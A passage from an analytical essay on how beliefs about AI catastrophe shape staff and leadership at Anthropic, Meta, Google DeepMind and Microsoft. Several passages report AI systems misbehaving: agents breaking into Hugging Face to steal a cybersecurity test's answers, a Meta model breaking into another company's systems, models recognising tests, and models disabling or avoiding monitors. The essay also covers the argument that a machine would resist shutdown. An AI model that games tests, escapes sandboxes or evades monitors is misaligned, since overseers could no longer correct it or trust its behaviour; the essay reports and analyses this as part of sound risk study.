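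2. Things are likelier to go well if cautious developers are among the leaders.
3. Cautious people therefore lower the risk by building it themselves.

None of this requires the risk to be small. Suppose that, if Anthropic stays out, powerful AI still arrives with probability *a*, and that AI causes a catastrophe with probability *r* if it arrives. Staying out then leaves a risk of *a* × *r*. Suppose that if Anthropic builds, AI is certain to arrive, but the company's caution cuts the danger by a fraction *k*. Building is the safer choice when

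(1 − *k*) × *r* < *a* × *r*, which simplifies to *k* > 1 − *a*.

The size of the danger, *r*, cancels out. If there is a 90% chance that others would build powerful AI anyway, Anthropic has to cut the danger by more than a tenth to justify itself. Say it cuts the danger by a fifth. An employee who puts *r* at 30% thinks the company's work lowers the risk from 27% to 24%, and a colleague who puts it at 3% thinks it lowers the risk from 2.7% to 2.4%. They disagree tenfold about the danger and agree about what to do. (The sum leaves out the benefits of AI, which give the less worried colleague a further reason to build. It also leaves out the pay.)

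The claim that AI is coming anyway is awkward because the people making it are building AI. If researchers at several labs refused together, *a* would be lower than each of them assumes when deciding alone. Anthropic also speeds up AI development. By Mowshowitz's reading, its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a lab that stops alone changes little and loses its influence, which is why Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down. That was a good reply in 2021, when Anthropic was a small startup and the frontier would have advanced without it. It is weaker now that Anthropic is one of the leaders, because its absence would presumably slow progress more.

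A second doubt is whether cautious developers stay cautious once they lead. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic's leaders of breaking the company's founding promise and moving steadily towards OpenAI's positions, and in February 2026 the company dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally. But Anthropic has also shown in two cases that it is willing to lose money for its principles. It refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. However, the military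 dispute wasn't about catastrophe from AI escaping control, and a lab can stop releasing models while it continues to train them.

The race to the top is the hardest part to verify. Dubach argues that Anthropic must stay competitive at the work it calls dangerous to get rivals to improve their safety practices, and that rivals have less reason to copy it as they lose customers to it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have safety frameworks structured much like Anthropic's policy, which is some evidence that rivals do follow it. Dubach points out that similar pressure from regulators could also have produced the resemblance. He suggests comparing how fast capabilities and safety practices spread between labs, and thinks the evidence up to May 2026 leaned towards capabilities spreading faster.

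So *k* is mostly a matter of judgement. Anyone at Anthropic who estimates it is judging their own employer and has reasons to choose a high value, including friends, shares and the wish to have spent the last few years well.

### Who gets hired

Anthropic could select staff for two separate beliefs, one about how dangerous AI is and the other about whether building it carefully makes things safer. The best public evidence about its early hiring comes from Ivan Vendrov, a former employee who was considering an offer in October 2022. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls that after his interviews a founder took him aside for a relaxed talk about how to make AI go well. Vendrov said governments would do nothing about AI until far too late. The founder said this was wrong, and that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov now thinks this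 was the moment he decided to join.

Anthropic had already told Vendrov it wanted him, so the talk was meant more to attract him than to test him. It did attract him, even though the two men disagreed. A recruiter also asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, and mentioned that all the founders had done so. Candidates learn from such a question what sort of colleagues they would have, and it may put off people who come mainly for the money. Vendrov's other offer was a short contract on OpenAI's governance team, which suggests that both labs were recruiting from the same small circle.

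Vendrov wrote from memory, four years later, about one junior job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with having "hired and worked to establish" a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers it inadequate. Nobody outside the company seems to know how interviewers judge a candidate's values or how many people fail on them. Knowing how Anthropic would treat two hypothetical applicants would help show what it selects for. One is an excellent engineer who thinks talk of extinction is silly, and the other is an equally good engineer who thinks AI is so dangerous that nobody should build it but would like to do safety research. Turning down only the first would mean that Anthropic selects for worry about AI, while turning down only the second would mean that it selects for willingness to build it.

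Palazzolo, in *Anthropic*, charts 64 people with power at the company and finds former OpenAI staff in various departments. Prominent people in the AI safety community encouraged engineers to apply from the start. 80,000 Hours, the careers organization that critics pressed to delist OpenAI, has also recommended Anthropic. This encouragement attracts people who already worry about AI before they are interviewed.

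Anthropic has since grown from a few hundred people in late 2023 to roughly 2,500 two years later, according to Dubach, and to around 3,000 in May 2026, according to Palazzolo. If it started from 300 and nobody left, nine in ten of the staff in May had arrived within about two and a half years. In the first two of those years, Anthropic hired four or five people every working day, far too many for a founder to talk to each one individually. People the founders hired, and then people hired by those recruits, have to select new staff. If each round of recruiters kept 90% of the founders' criteria, three rounds would leave 73%.

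Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $380 billion five months later, so a job there was also attractive to people with no opinion about extinction. The company's growth probably made its staff more varied than they were when Vendrov joined. It may not have reduced the share who worry about extinction, since Anthropic's fame also reaches more people who do.

Socialization may also contribute to the beliefs of Anthropic's staff. Rowland Manthorpe, a British journalist who spent months talking to the company's technical staff, thinks they have an unusually strong set of shared beliefs. In *Notes on Anthropic*, he describes interviewing Miles McCain, a researcher there, about people whom AI had misled. Afterwards McCain mentioned a former professor who expected AI to improve the quality of advice enormously. Manthorpe told McCain he should have said that in the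 interview, and McCain answered, "That's not the Anthropic way." Manthorpe concludes that the staff's fear about AI is sincere and that they sometimes seem afraid of sounding too positive.

McCain's answer is evidence of what people at Anthropic feel free to say, which is not quite the same as what they believe. It suggests caution about their public statements, because an employee who predicts disaster may be following the norm at Anthropic rather than speaking against it, as he would be at most companies.

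### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, the main stage of training a language model. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He expected systems that would acquire real power and resources and could soon "hack anything" (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red*, 2026). He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

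He criticized Anthropic's founding argument. He wrote that staff there believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves. He thought the answer might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and that a private company should not launch the final stage of AI development from its own Slack. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", which is almost word for word the first step of the founding argument.

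Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that this was two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised at least as harshly, so he had little to gain financially. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners in overseeing its models. He said colleagues were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead.

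That remark is relevant to the sum above because the worse employees think the other labs are, the larger they will think *k* is, regardless of how much good their own lab does. If a company's employees distrust its rivals, they would find the founding argument convincing even if it were false.

Coxon said he finally left because of that pressure combined with models becoming harder to monitor. Models can now detect when developers are testing them, and this had gone from science fiction to a daily fact of his work. So he seems to have changed his views in response to evidence, some of which he saw inside the labs.

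Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024, according to a blogger's analysis, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The launch was planned, since the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted. Paddo doubts that the message explains the attention, because other researchers had resigned with a similar message, and points instead to the people still employed at the labs who publicly agreed with Coxon.

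### What Hubinger, Marks and Amodei replied

Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that nobody so senior had been this frank about it before.

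Hubinger's estimate is less unusual than the reaction to it suggests. Nolan points out that in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from people losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate was higher, at more than 10%, and covered only ten years. He leads the work meant to prevent this outcome and has stayed at Anthropic, which makes him a clear example of someone who thinks the danger is high and that Anthropic should still build AI.

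Samuel Marks, who had observed that concern rises with seniority, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. He wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear less responsible competitors. The fear of less responsible competitors is also Anthropic's founding argument, but that argument omits commercial pressure.

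The seniority pattern Marks described could come from when people joined, rather than from founders' influence or access to secret models. At a company that has grown tenfold, senior people are often those who joined early, when the staff came from a small circle of people worried about AI. The pattern would then reflect who was hiring and applying in 2021, not the effects of promotion. Comparing senior staff who arrived last year with junior staff who have been there since the beginning would help test this explanation. Marks was also writing about AI developers in general, so he may have had more than one company in mind.

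In a CNN interview five days after the resignation, Amodei said that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which had come out a day earlier, he raised similar worries about self-improving AI, including at Anthropic, but wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Paddo thinks the two men agree about the danger and disagree about who should be in charge of it. That seems mostly right, though they also differ over what is feasible. Coxon thinks a temporary ban might be possible if enough researchers demanded one, while Amodei is planning for there to be no ban.

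### Sharma and other departures

Mrinank Sharma, a more senior safety researcher than Coxon, joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its safeguards research team. He resigned in February 2026, seven months before Coxon, and published the letter he had sent to his colleagues. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* reports that he listed work he was glad to have done, including research into why models flatter their users and defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company had put into use. He had also written an early safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

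Sharma's letter is much vaguer about why he left. He wrote that the world was in peril, "and not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from a series of connected crises. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that he also described recurring pressure on employees to set aside their core values. He gave no probability of catastrophe and did not accuse Anthropic of any particular lapse. Leike's complaint at OpenAI resembles the remark about values, but Leike named what his team had lacked. The letter gives little reason to think Sharma left because he was more worried about AI than his colleagues were.

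Other people leave on good terms. Thariq left in October 2026 after working on the company's coding tool for more than a year. EconoTimes' *Thariq Says He Left Anthropic After More Than a Year* (2026) reports that he praised the mission and said he trusted his colleagues to lead it. Three departures from a staff of about 3,000 can't establish a pattern, and journalists hear mostly about the dramatic ones. No one has published a count for Anthropic like Kokotajlo's for OpenAI.

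### Worried staff who agree about building

A company that hires only people willing to build advanced AI won't necessarily end up with people who think it's fairly safe, as the replies to Coxon show. Hubinger, Marks and Amodei all consider the danger serious, and all three work on building advanced AI.

Suppose that of a hundred possible recruits, forty put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and sixty put it at 3%, for a mean of 13.8%. Suppose also that a lab can hire only people who think working there is right, and that thirty of the sixty less worried people do. At a lab with a reputation for carelessness, perhaps only four of the forty worried people would join, and the mean among recruits would be 6.2%. At a lab whose founders have a good argument for why worried people should build, thirty of the forty might join, and the mean would be 16.5%. Recruits to both labs are willing to build,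 but those at the second are more worried on average than the pool they came from.

The argument may also affect people after they join. Someone who thinks their work has a 20% chance of contributing to human extinction might leave a lab that offers no justification for taking that risk, or gradually persuade themselves that the figure is nearer 2%. At Anthropic they can keep believing the 20% figure and tell themselves that it would be 25% without them. This is speculative, but it would help explain why so much fear of AI persists among people who are paid to build it.

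Attrition at such a lab would mainly remove people who stop believing the argument for building. Coxon may have thought the danger no greater than Hubinger did, but he left because he no longer accepted that Anthropic had to be the one to build it. His departure made the remaining staff slightly more united on that question and probably no less worried. Further evidence of danger may also do little to change their minds about building, because it raises *r*, which cancels out of the decision. They would need evidence that the other labs would stop if Anthropic did, or that Anthropic's caution was doing less good than they thought.

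## Meta's scepticism under Yann LeCun and after him

For more than a decade, Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, dismissed the fear of AI catastrophe that brought Anthropic's founders together. Meta replaced most of its AI leadership in 2025, and LeCun left at the end of that year. If a lab's beliefs about catastrophe depend on who works there, Meta's should have changed.

Yann LeCun joined Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2013 to set up its research laboratory, FAIR (now short for Fundamental AI Research). He later shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. LeCun was one likely source of Meta's outlook. The other, its co-founder Mark Zuckerberg, stayed when LeCun left.

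### LeCun's arguments and the replies

LeCun thinks large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mostly from text and have no good model of the physical world. In 2024 he compared them with a small child. The largest models had then trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about 20 million bytes a second through the eyes, which makes

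16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes,

or roughly fifty times as much. He also argued that a model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time will drift into error. If each token has a probability *e* of spoiling the answer for good, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is 1%, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000.

The second calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't go back and fix them. Newer models do fix their errors, and they get very long arguments right. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. A month earlier LeCun had told an audience in Seoul that AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software, as 박 reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). The exception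 is large because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. LeCun also expects a different kind of AI to reach human level eventually, and he is trying to build it, so if he is right about language models, the danger is only delayed.

LeCun also argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that animals evolved a survival instinct, which leads to the urge to dominate, and that AI never had to evolve. In an interview that Business Insider summarises, LeCun called fears of extinction "preposterous" and said that the cleverest people, such as Einstein, aren't the ones who try to rule others.

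The main reply is instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates with a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to resist being switched off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct (Parlons Futur reproduces the remark). When Russell and LeCun argued about this on Facebook in 2019, LeCun answered that only a very stupid designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards (*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*).

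The Hugging Face break-in looks a lot like the coffee robot. OpenAI's models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, so the break-in can be explained without supposing that they wanted power. LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He says that the agents did exactly what people had asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. But Russell's worry is that a machine can do what people asked and still cause harm they never wanted. The two men now seem to disagree mainly about how easily engineers can prevent this.

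LeCun thinks engineers can make AI safe by building the right objectives into it. He has proposed AI that predicts the consequences of its actions and can choose only plans that satisfy fixed constraints, such as not hurting people. Engineers would improve these constraints over time, much as they made jet engines reliable. In Seoul he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also expects AI to improve gradually, and at different times in different fields, so that no system suddenly becomes powerful enough to take over.

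This has two problems. First, nobody knows how to write "don't hurt people" precisely enough for a machine far more capable than its designers, and labs don't write goals into today's models at all. They train the models and hope that the values carry over to new situations, which worries Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI. Second, jet engines became safe because engineers could study crashes and ground the planes, and neither is possible with a system that people can no longer switch off. In explaining the break-ins, LeCun himself told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, "totally preventable" accidents will keep happening at the labs most likely to build dangerous systems.

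### How far Meta shared his view

Meta's conduct in those years fits LeCun's opinions, but much of it also fits Zuckerberg's business interests. The best-known example is the open release of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of Meta's Llama models, which first appeared in 2023. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, alter it and remove its safeguards, and Meta can't take it back. People who thought a model might contribute to a catastrophe would be reluctant to release it this way.

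Zuckerberg gave commercial reasons for releasing Meta's models openly in an open letter of July 2024. Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so it loses little by giving them away. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model, the way its apps had depended on Apple's phones. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 5% could have accepted both reasons.

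The timing suggests that Zuckerberg's reasons mattered more than LeCun's. On 30 July 2025, while LeCun was still at Meta, Zuckerberg published an essay promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) covered. He wrote that Meta would be careful about which capabilities to open source, according to 凤凰网's *小扎炮轰AI末日论* (2026). Meta did not release the weights of its next big model, Muse Spark. In August 2026, after LeCun had left, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would resume some open releases. It opened the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

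The scope of Meta's safety work is better evidence that the lab agreed with LeCun. Meta had people working on bias, abuse and dangerous answers, but no publicly known team like OpenAI's Superalignment. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI products. It signed international safety commitments in May 2024 and later presented its Frontier AI Framework as the result. The framework covered people using AI for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but it had no section on AI escaping human control.

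Other senior people at Meta expressed views similar to LeCun's. Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR until 2025, complained in 2023 that once someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, nobody can discuss other outcomes rationally. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs, called that summer's models "quite stupid". Both were executives speaking in public, though, and no one has published a survey of FAIR's researchers from those years.

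Zuckerberg was a sceptic by 2017, when he called people who drum up doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". LeCun had worked for him for more than three years by then and may have persuaded him. Zuckerberg may also have already shared LeCun's optimism when he hired him.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Critics panned it, and Meta later admitted that it had used specialised versions of the model to get some of its published test scores, as Fortune (2026) reports. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Zuckerberg put Scale's 28-year-old co-founder, Alexandr Wang, at the centre of Meta's AI work. Wang became chief AI officer and head of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Like Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the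 investment was largely a way to hire people.

Zuckerberg then recruited from rivals, offering some researchers very large sums. In a memo on 30 June, he named eleven new hires, including seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became chief scientist of the new division in July.

FAIR became part of the division, and LeCun now reported to Wang. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI teams, including FAIR, but spared the group with most of the new recruits. The next month LeCun announced that he was leaving to start his own company, AMI Labs. According to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026), he was raising $1 billion for it by June 2026. FAIR still exists, but Meta's most capable models come from other teams.

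LeCun left because he wanted to work on AI that learns how the physical world behaves and thought the new recruits cared only about language models, not because Meta had become too worried about catastrophe. But the two issues are related, because people who expect language models to keep improving are more likely to fear them, as Anthropic's founders did. When Zuckerberg hired researchers who could build the best language models and believed in doing so, he probably brought in more fear of catastrophe without seeking it. Zuckerberg himself shared the belief that the models would keep improving, but not the fear.

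### What the new leaders say

Before he joined Meta, Wang had published concerns about AI that LeCun would probably not have endorsed. In March 2025 he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. They warn that AI systems doing AI research could improve so quickly that people lose control of them, and that a country close to such a breakthrough would alarm its rivals. They expect countries to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far, and they want governments to keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists.

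On 22 November 2026, after the Riemann proof, Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". He wrote that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that the remaining obstacles are know-how, plumbing and experiments. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He concluded, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). He also accused the industry of lazy thinking for treating superintelligence as inevitable.

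Zhao is more guarded. He signed the July 2026 staff letter, which did not ask any lab to slow down yet. In his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter's website, he wrote that labs are very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure, and that this will bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". He gave no probability, and someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could have written the same thing. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, and Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research, also signed the letter.

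On the day the letter came out, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. He set out his view two weeks later in a long essay. Chan and Ortutay (2026) point out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after news that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems.

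In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years, so he does not share LeCun's doubts about language models. He fears that a few institutions will control it. In a newspaper article that July, he argued that if only one person could afford a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win even bad cases, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He told Axios that centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks other people talk about. He also wrote that any policy delaying American models by even a month could add significant risk, because foreign models would get ahead.

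His example assumes that each lawyer obeys its client. Distributing AI widely is a sensible protection against a tyrant or a monopoly, but it does nothing about systems that nobody controls, and it could make them harder to recall. Zuckerberg relies on the incentives he cited in September, when he rejected a slowdown, to guard against that danger. He points out that Meta held back its Muse agent for months (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026). In October 2026, as Meta released two new models that he said had reached the frontier, he again rejected a coordinated slowdown (Forlini, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, 2026).

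| | LeCun | Wang | Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the present kind of AI surpass people? | No, it needs a different design | Yes, and soon | Yes, within a few years |
| Could people lose control of it? | Not if engineers do their job | Yes, if self-improvement is unconstrained | Perhaps, but concentrated power worries him more |
| What should labs do? | Build safeguards in and stop frightening the public | Leave the "default path" and keep people in charge | Give everyone access, without a joint slowdown |

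### Meta's safety framework

In April 2026 Meta replaced its old framework with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which has a section on loss of control. Meta defines this as a situation in which people lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down AI systems that could have a large effect on the world, and can't feasibly regain it. The framework concentrates on two ways this could begin:

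- Developers can no longer judge a model before releasing it, because AI research moves faster than their tests or because the model recognises a test and behaves better during it.
- Developers can no longer monitor a model in use, because it disables the monitors or learns to avoid them.

A footnote adds that a system beyond human control can't realistically be expected always to perform as intended, and that a system that stops doing so would eventually cause catastrophic harm. LeCun, by contrast, trusts designers to keep their systems within the limits they set.

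The framework also gives worried people some power. Wang, the chief AI officer, and Yue, the director of alignment and risk, assign each model a risk level before accounting for safeguards and decide whether to approve its release. Zuckerberg has promised that Meta's independent board will be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them.

The framework leaves Meta plenty of room for judgement, though. At the highest risk level, Meta may continue developing a model if the catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and must protect the weights only as far as is "commercially practicable". In July 2026, Meta (2026) rated Muse Spark 1.1 "high risk" before safeguards in at least one area but "moderate or lower" for loss of control, and released it with safeguards added. The framework is also weaker evidence of belief than Wang's post, because Meta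 had legal reasons to write it. Its explanation of what Meta will publish refers to changing regulatory requirements.

### New people or new evidence

Meta's research leaders went from dismissing loss of control to warning about it, possibly without any of them changing their minds. LeCun saw the same progress as everyone else and still called an AI takeover science fiction in October 2026, ten months after leaving. Wang was worried before he arrived. Turnover therefore seems a better explanation for the shift than leaders revising their beliefs.

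The change of staff may not explain why Meta became more worried, because the evidence changed at the same time. Wang cites two years of advances in coding, hacking and AI agents, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026), so he may have become more worried since 2025. Nobody has published what Zhao thought before he joined. Meta might also have become more worried by 2026 if it had kept its old staff. LeCun hasn't changed his mind, but he is a poor guide to how the others would have reacted, because he is famous for his scepticism and has defended it for years. Asking FAIR researchers who stayed throughout whether their views changed would be a better test.

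The same problem affects the comparison between senior and junior staff. Several of Meta's senior researchers are worried even though its founder is not, which fits the idea that seeing unreleased models causes worry. But Wang held his views before he had seen any of Meta's unreleased models, so his case is better evidence about whom Zuckerberg hired than about the effect of seeing those models.

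Zuckerberg matters most among those who stayed, and his view has shifted a little. In his 2024 letter he referred to the worst outcomes as science fiction scenarios. By August 2026 he was writing that humanity must keep control of superintelligence so that it "serves rather than endangers us". He may have changed his mind on his own, or Wang and Zhao may have influenced him. His view has shifted much less than the change of scientists might suggest, and he has most of the power. Suppose he puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and has 80% of the say, while the top scientist has the other 20%. Replacing a scientist who says 0% with one who says 20% raises the plain average of the two from 0.5% to 10.5%, but raises the average weighted by power only from 0.8% to 4.8%.

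Meta has kept the parts of its old outlook that Zuckerberg holds. In 2023 LeCun warned that talk of extinction would leave a few companies in control of AI, and this warning is now the main theme of Zuckerberg's essays. Meta still favours open weights when it suits the business and still opposes a coordinated slowdown. Since LeCun left, its outlook no longer includes the belief that language models are a dead end or the confidence that loss of control needs no plan.

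No one outside Meta knows what would happen if Wang wanted to stop a model that Zuckerberg wanted to release. When critics attacked Wang's November post, he defended Meta by citing Muse's delay and Zuckerberg's call for labs to use most of their computing power for customers rather than for self-improving AI.

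## Beliefs that arrive by acquisition at Google and Microsoft

Alexandr Wang joined Meta through its deal with Scale AI and brought his published worries about AI with him. Google also gained senior AI leaders through its deal for DeepMind, as did Microsoft through its deal with Inflection. Mustafa Suleyman had helped found both startups, so some of the same people's ideas reached both buyers. A group that arrives this way may keep its view of the risk, persuade the buyer, or lose that view among thousands of new colleagues.

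### DeepMind's conditions

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was worried about AI well before the company had built anything dangerous. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century, with engineered pathogens a close second. When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, Legg said the chance might be 5% or 50% in the period just after AI reached human level, and that nobody had a good estimate. Demis Hassabis gave no figure, but he helped persuade Elon Musk in 2012 that AI could be dangerous.

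When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, DeepMind's founders required that Google not use their technology for military purposes and that an ethics board oversee it. They had reportedly turned down a larger offer from Facebook, which would not accept such a board. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a separate agreement would give the board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind built. The founders would have had little reason to bargain over who controlled AGI if they thought it harmless, so these conditions are better evidence of their beliefs than an interview, especially if the founders gave up money to get them.

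The conditions did not last. Google never announced who sat on the ethics board. A safety board reportedly met once, in 2015 at the headquarters of Musk's SpaceX, and Musk helped found OpenAI a few months later. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. One plan would have turned DeepMind into a company without ordinary shareholders, which Google would fund but not fully control. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended the talks in 2021 and that a body made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work.

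In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. About 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter in 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts. Opposition to military work differs from fear of extinction, but the episode shows that a seller's conditions offer little protection once the buyer owns the company and nobody outside can enforce them.

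The founders' beliefs seem to have lasted better than their conditions. In 2011 Legg put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, and he gave the same estimate in 2023, after nine years at Google. His forecast is about timing rather than catastrophe, but few people have given a comparable estimate both before an acquisition and long after it, and working at Google does not appear to have changed Legg's. In 2023 Legg and Hassabis also signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

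### The merger with Google Brain

Google had a second large AI laboratory, Google Brain, which Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng started inside the company in 2011. Ng soon left, and later compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But Brain also employed people who were worried about AI, including Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, who helped write an influential paper on AI accidents while working there in 2016 and later left.

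In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind under Hassabis. DeepMind had failed to win independence from Google, but its co-founder now ran most of Google's advanced AI research. Legg became chief AGI scientist. The merger was the group's best opportunity to influence Google with its beliefs about catastrophe, if it could do so at all.

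In April 2025 Google DeepMind described an AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, that studies extreme risks and recommends safety measures. It works with the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews the lab's research and projects. Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher, led a group working on safety and alignment. Since February 2025, Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has covered models that deceive their developers. Meta's first framework, from the same month, left out loss of control. Google and Meta faced similar outside pressure, so the frameworks probably differ partly because of who wrote them.

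However, Hassabis gained his new authority because Google was afraid of falling behind. DeepMind had built a chatbot called Sparrow in 2022 but had not released it to the public. After the merger, the lab's main job was to build Gemini, Google's answer to ChatGPT. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published any account of the model's safety tests, and sixty British members of parliament later accused the company of breaking its commitments. The lapse fits a familiar pattern in which the worried people keep their jobs and their opinions, but the buyer decides when a model comes out. It could also have happened at an independent DeepMind, since OpenAI and Anthropic face the same commercial pressure.

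### Suleyman's route to Microsoft

Suleyman stopped running projects at DeepMind in 2019, moved to Google and left in 2022 to start Inflection with Karén Simonyan, another DeepMind researcher, and the investor Reid Hoffman. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic is. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the company's roughly seventy employees, and paid Inflection a reported $650 million, mostly to license its technology. According to 新浪网's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026), Suleyman was to run Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot and other consumer products, and report directly to chief executive Satya Nadella.

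Suleyman had published *The Coming Wave*, a book about the dangers of AI and synthetic biology, six months before he joined. Its central idea is containment, meaning people's ability to control a technology, limit it and if necessary shut it down. He thought containment looked close to impossible but that people had to achieve it anyway. Unlike Legg, though, he dismissed the debate about existential risk as a distraction from practical problems, in an interview with MIT Technology Review the month the book came out. In the same interview, he said that AI should not be allowed to improve its own code without oversight.

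Suleyman's position three years later is much the same. In September 2026 he rejected Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction as "not really a helpful frame", but also said that nobody should want to create something people can't control (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). By November the idea of AI improving AI was making him "really, really nervous" (Abhijith M B 2026, *Really, really nervous*). He has no published numerical estimate of catastrophe risk, and it would be wrong to read his refusal to give one as a low estimate. He seems to have brought a fairly stable worry about losing control of AI to Microsoft.

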